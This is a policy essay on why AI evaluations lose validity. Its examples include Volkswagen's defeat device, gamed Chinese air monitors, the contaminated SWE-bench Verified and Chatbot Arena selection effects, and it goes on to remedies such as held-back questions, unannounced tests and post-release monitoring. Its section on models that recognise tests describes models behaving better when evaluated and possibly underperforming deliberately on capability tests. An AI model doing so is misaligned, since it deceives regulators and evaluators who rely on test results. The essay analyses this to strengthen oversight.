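An official table can add little to the largest companies' motive to build more capable models, because companies already earn billions from them. It may matter more to a newer company that needs attention from customers and investors. Keeping results secret also has drawbacks. Banks, for example, could prepare for Claude Mythos Preview partly because AISI published what the model could do.

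Officials can reduce the harm by choosing what they publish beside the capability score. In their assessment of K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model scored 32% on a benchmark for writing attacks and that its safeguards allowed such work. If a developer quotes the 32%, customers who look it up may also read about the safeguards. Officials could go further by publishing only whether a model exceeds a danger threshold and giving the full score only to regulators and defenders. This would remove most of the advertising value of a few extra points, but crossing the threshold would still bring prestige.

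### The limits on CAISI's reports

Government results can influence buyers only if the government publishes them. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

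Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking that CAISI be allowed to publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

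Some reports still appeared afterwards. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST's publication list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models are Chinese. But in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun to ask why in August. The accounts are compatible if the pause covers mainly American models, but this is an inference because the administration has not explained its policy.

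CAISI's assessments of Chinese models still include American models for comparison. On the benchmark for writing attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards to measure full ability. The same report compares how often some American models answer sensitive biological questions with those safeguards on, so a determined reader can learn a good deal. But since June there has been no public assessment devoted to a new American model, like the one that the American and British institutes published together in 2024.

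Chinese and American developers therefore face different incentives. A Chinese developer knows that an American agency may publish the weaknesses in its safeguards within weeks of a release, and that customers will read about them. An American developer has to satisfy officials in private. That can be a strong motive, as the export controls on Anthropic showed, but customers, insurers and journalists do not see the findings. They also cannot learn much about how the private reviews work, since the administration has declined to hand over key documents about its testing framework despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

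Britain's AISI fills part of the gap. In July it published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and it has also published results for American models, including Mythos Preview. American customers can read these results too. But AISI, like private evaluators, needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release.

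## When developers or models adapt to the test

A published score gives a developer a reason to improve its product or to find an easier way to raise the score. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart made the general point that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

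An AI test can become misleading in three ways. The developer may game it, as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests. The test questions may end up in the model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. The model may also behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. Fines can deter developers from gaming a test, but they do little about leaked questions that nobody knows are in the training data.

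Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is any systematic gap between score and quality, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the leading models. Adaptation works mainly through ξ, and asking more questions of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose quality varies among developers with a standard deviation of 10 points, and ignore random error. If ξ varies by only 2 points, a developer with a 20-point lead is probably about 19 points better. If some developers game the test heavily and others don't, so that ξ also varies by 10 points, the same lead suggests a difference of only 10.

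### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test. When the software detected signs that the car was on a dynamometer, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The test was easy to recognise because it followed a fixed procedure, which was also what made dynamometer results comparable.

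The researchers who exposed this fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, so it paid for road tests of three diesels sold in America, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that ran the tests. In spring 2013 CAFEE's engineers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them over five routes in California. They also drove one car to Washington State and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres. A state laboratory put two of the cars through the official test.

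Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Official test, grams per km | Road emissions compared with the limit | Road emissions compared with the car's own test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times | About 30 to 70 times |
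| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times | About 14 to 54 times |
| C | Not tested | At or below it, except about 10 times on hilly roads | – |

Both cars that took the official test passed it easily. Cold engines emit more NOx, but these were already warm on the road, and the engineers had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions covered only the three cars, and they did not name the makes. The university later identified the two dirtiest as Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)). A sample of three is too small to estimate a fleet's average, but it was enough to reveal a discrepancy this large.

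The study could not establish why emissions were high on the road, and the cause could have been innocent. California and the EPA investigated for more than a year. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a voluntary recall, then admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, after the agencies made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Both the independent measurement and the power to withhold approval were necessary to expose the software. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 per car. The EPA began screening for defeat devices in its routine checks.

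European drivers had bought far more diesels, and there the gap between laboratory and road emissions went well beyond one company's software. Diesels that passed the laboratory test at 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on the road on average, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The ICCT later compiled road tests of 541 diesels and found that those built to the older Euro 5 standard averaged 4.1 times their limit. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) attributes the gap to weaknesses in both the test and its enforcement. A manufacturer could do well on the test by designing for laboratory conditions, without installing a defeat device.

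Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass a test on real roads as well as a better laboratory test. To allow for measurement error, the rules at first let NOx emissions on the road reach 2.1 times the limit. This fell to 1.43 times from 2020 and 1.1 times in September 2023, which reduced a diesel's allowance from 168 milligrams per kilometre to 114 and then 88. The Joint Research Centre has tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all met the limits that applied to them. The centre is part of the Commission, so it was assessing the Commission's own policy, and the finding covers only the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules define. Even so, some earlier diesels had emitted several grams per kilometre, and neither objection could account for an improvement of that size. The change was slow, since the Commission had started work on road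 testing in 2007.

### China's air monitors

Officials can game a measure as readily as companies can. In China, city leaders' promotions depended partly on air quality. Until 2013, the cities themselves collected the data and sent it to the central government. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that reported readings automatically in real time. The stations kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10, a category of fine dust.

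*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings from just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of 99.5. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, which indicates that the reporting had changed rather than the air, and that cities had been reporting only about two-thirds of the true level. Of the 74 cities where the effect could be estimated separately, 33 had clearly underreported, and these tended to be poorer and more polluted. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents as well as the central government.

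Cities then adapted to the new system. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that cities concentrated their cleanup near the monitors, where pollution fell 3.2% relative to areas farther away. This did improve the air for people who lived near a monitor. Other officials sprayed water around the sensors or stuffed cotton into the inlets.

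In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies, which it chose and paid directly. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report that cities responded by giving other work to the company that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given its monitoring company a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. After such contracts, the stations reported less pollution, with no matching drop in satellite measurements. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in those cities.

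The evidence for collusion is weaker than the evidence from automation. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, points out that each satellite reading covers an area about 10 kilometres across. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the air at the station would really improve but the satellite reading would stay the same. A city might also hire the company that already runs its national monitors for convenience. Yang adds that the reform at least made cheating more expensive, because officials who had once tampered for free now had to award a contract. But some of the companies' staff did take part in tampering. In Linfen in 2018, police detained 16 people, including employees of the monitoring company, for interference that had cut readings by 30% to 50%.

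### When training absorbs the test

AI developers train models on text and code from the public internet, where many benchmarks are published. A model trained on the questions may do well from memory, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into the training data by accident.

The most consequential case so far is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and which became the usual measure of how well a model can program. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

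OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them. In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention. If the 82 could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

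Some models already knew details of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to the release notes of the later, repaired version of the software. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI then checked its own model, one from Anthropic and one from Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

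A regulator could not correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score, because faulty tests lower scores, leaked answers raise them, and the balance depends on what each developer trained on. SWE-bench Verified was also built carefully, with three experts reviewing every problem before publication, yet it lasted 18 months. The EU's AI Act took about three times as long to reach its first duties for general-purpose models, so a benchmark named in a bill could easily be obsolete before the law applied.

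Benchmarks would wear out even without leaks, because models get better. Esposito and Zhang describe the power of a question to tell leading models apart as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, z is how far the question has leaked, and φ is a curve that peaks when difficulty and ability match. Suppose the leading models always solve 350 of a benchmark's 500 questions and never solve 50. Only the other 100 distinguish between them, and if half of those have leaked, 50 remain. A model that solves 60% of these has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, although the published score appears to rest on 500 questions.

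### Picking the best of many attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could game Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors vote between two unnamed models. The site let these developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Chatbot Arena seems well protected against leaked test questions because users write new ones every day, but that does not stop developers from choosing which scores to publish.

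Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so luck can easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Those margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, which allows an estimate of how much luck alone can raise a score. The highest score among N equally good versions will on average exceed their true score by 0.56 standard errors (about 6 points) when N is 2, 1.54 (about 17 points) when N is 10 and 2.0 (about 22 points) when N is 27. Customers would hardly notice a 22-point difference, but it could lift a model several places in the ranking.

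LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that some of the claims were wrong and that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. The part of the bias due to luck does shrink quickly. If a score rests on 2,000 votes from before the choice and 18,000 from after it, a bias of 22 points shrinks to about 2. But new votes do not remove the advantage a developer gets by tuning a model to please voters. Meta had done this with the version of Llama 4 it entered, which the site described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). That version ranked second, while the version the public could download ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

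Developers can also train on what the Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site and which felt disadvantaged there, but readers can accept the results of the experiments on identical copies and on training data without agreeing that it was.

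The organisers have since tightened the rules. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests early is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the table. A regulator that tests models before release needs the same rule, with a penalty for a false statement.

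### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) treats as an established finding. This resembles Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but engineers wrote the car's software to cheat, whereas a model may acquire such a tendency in training without anyone intending it. A model may also behave better in a test without hiding anything, just as most people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

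Clean results are much less useful to a regulator if the model can recognise when it is being tested. By the rule of three, 300 harmful requests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the requests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 30 were informative, and the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 10%. If it recognised 99%, only three were informative, which is too few to rule out almost any failure rate. The regulator seldom knows what share the model recognised, and more tests of the same kind do not help to find out.

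Adaptation to the test affects behaviour evaluations more than capability evaluations. A model that breaks into a mock network has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the exercise, so a high score is still evidence of ability. A low score becomes less reassuring, because the model might have deliberately done badly, which nobody can tell from the score alone.

Liability is also harder to establish when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. The EU can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a developer could say that it neither designed the difference nor knew of it. American car law avoids most of this problem by defining a defeat device by its effect, as one that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required emission control. An AI rule could likewise require developers, without proof of intent, to look for differences between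 tests and use, report any they find, and correct those that matter. The developer's own records would be essential, because an outside evaluator sees the model only in tests.

### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues think these failures share a cause. They argue that the same companies, incentives and competitive pressures shape both the models and the tests, so AI oversight depends on measurements that are not independent of what they measure. Once a score matters, developers organise their work around it. Gasser and colleagues consider this problem worse in AI than in schools or factories, where a person has to study the test, find a way to beat it and carry it out. A model's training can do all of this automatically. When a benchmark fails, the usual response is to build a harder one, which soon fails in the same way.

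Their remedies are for the institutions that do the measuring. A review body should regularly check whether each test still tracks the ability or harm it was meant to track. Warning signs would include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, leading models getting similar scores, test material leaking into training data, and scores that improve while real-world results do not. Officials should use several measures that can be checked against one another and avoid combining them into a single score, since a model may become safer in one respect and worse in another. Every major benchmark should have an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless somebody has shown that it still works.

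AI evaluation has been compared to the testing of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror with a faulty instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check. The comparison supports the case for reviewing instruments, but Hubble's mirror could not adapt to its test, and no competitor gained from its flaw. Volkswagen is the better precedent because it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests.

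Other regimes have dealt with Goodhart's law for decades, which is the strongest reply to the claim by Gasser and colleagues that a stable test inevitably breaks down under enough pressure. Examination boards write new questions every year, anti-doping officers arrive unannounced, and Europe moved its car tests onto the road. Pupils, athletes and carmakers all adapt, yet the results are still informative. China's figures stayed more accurate for years after automation. Gasser and colleagues are also too quick to say that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. A developer has to train the model on the test, or on something like it, before the model can adapt, and the developer cannot easily do so with questions it has never seen.

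But the successful regimes could measure pollution directly or check results against independent data, and AI testers mostly lack these advantages. Road tests measure the NOx that people breathe, so a carmaker can do well in every kind of driving only by making a cleaner car. Officials in China could compare air-quality monitors with data from satellites that no city controlled. An AI benchmark usually stands in for a harm that nobody measures directly, so its construct validity matters a great deal, and developers hold most of the data on how people use their models. Keeping a test secret and renewing it can make it harder to game without making it more relevant. The case for field-based tests of AI is therefore stronger than the case for harder benchmarks, though field-based tests are also the least developed.

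Expiry dates are the easiest remedy to adopt. On the illustrative figures used earlier, writing new hacking tasks and gathering human baselines for one evaluation would cost $320,000, or about $1.3 million a year for four hazards. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise steeply as models improve, because only a small number of experts can write questions that are hard for the best models. The law must also allow for delays in replacing a test. If a duty lapses with its benchmark, developers gain whenever the replacement is late. A rule could avoid this by keeping the old threshold in force, or requiring an independent assessment, until the new test is ready.

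Gasser and colleagues also want oversight to replace fixed targets with procedures, such as rules on who takes part in a review and what counts as evidence of harm. These are harder to enforce, because a promise to follow a reflective process is vague. Officials can enforce a numerical target even if they reconsider it every year.

### Defences and their limits

**Held-back questions** prevent most accidental leaks. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of questions that evaluators keep renewing, with public rules on how they choose and mark them. But a closed model usually runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can record every question the first time an evaluator asks it, which is why the EU's power to restrict logging matters. Secrecy also hides mistakes and conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this risk in leaderboards run by private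 companies such as Scale AI, which also sells training data to developers. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, outsiders could not have found its 82 faulty problems.

**Unannounced tests** are harder to prepare for. In American cities, officials have been about 10% more likely to ask residents to pollute less on days when air monitors were due to take samples, which suggests that they timed their requests to the known schedule. For AI, an inspector could open an ordinary account, repeat the requests that the product passed before release, and check whether the answers had changed. This would catch a developer that submitted one version and sold another, as the road tests caught Volkswagen. It can't be done before release, and it wouldn't reveal what the model can do without its safeguards. Surprise also doesn't help if the model detects that the requests are a test.

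Using several evaluators protects against one that is careless or captured, provided that they fail independently. If each of three misses a given problem 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model recognises the style of test they all use, causing all three to miss the problem, the chance that they all miss it rises to nearly 11%, and hiring a fourth would barely reduce it. Adding evaluators who use different methods therefore helps more than adding ones who use the same method. China's experience suggests that evaluators also need protection from side payments. A rule that stops developers from choosing their evaluator does little if they can hire the same firm for other work.

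**Monitoring after release** comes closest to Europe's road test. It can also detect failures too rare for any test to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, a tester with 300 questions will almost certainly miss it, but a random sample of 300,000 real conversations would probably contain about three. In March 2026 NIST published a report on such monitoring, which drew on experts from government, industry and universities. As Gasser and colleagues summarise it, tests before release had become sophisticated while monitoring afterwards lagged far behind, without settled methods or even common terms. NIST divides the task into six kinds of monitoring:

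| What to monitor | A question it might answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job as well as it did in tests? |
| Operation | Is the service reliable? |
| Human factors | Do people understand it, or trust it too much? |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does it still meet the rules that apply to it? |
| Large-scale impacts | What is it doing to society as a whole? |

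A regulator would usually have to rely on the developer for this information, and self-monitoring is easy to manipulate. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that an air monitor in Jersey City, which officials were suspected of switching off, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities expected bad air. China responded to this kind of problem by having readings sent straight to the central government. An AI regulator could similarly require a feed of agreed statistics, produced by a method it had approved, and spot-check them against the underlying logs, though users' privacy limits how much of those logs anyone should read. Models that people download and run themselves don't send logs to anyone, so a regulator would have to rely on tests and victims' reports.

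Incident reports describe real events, so they don't depend on a model failing to notice a test. Their number depends on how hard people look and how willing they are to report, as with COVID-19 cases, so a fall may only mean that people are reporting less. Developers also make the initial decision about which incidents are serious, which was the weakness in the RubyGems case. Reports work best when someone notices the harm and can connect it to its source. Volkswagen's cars produced no such reports in seven years, because nobody with asthma could trace an attack to a particular make of car. If a chatbot made millions of people slightly more confident in bad decisions, that harm might go unreported for the same reason.
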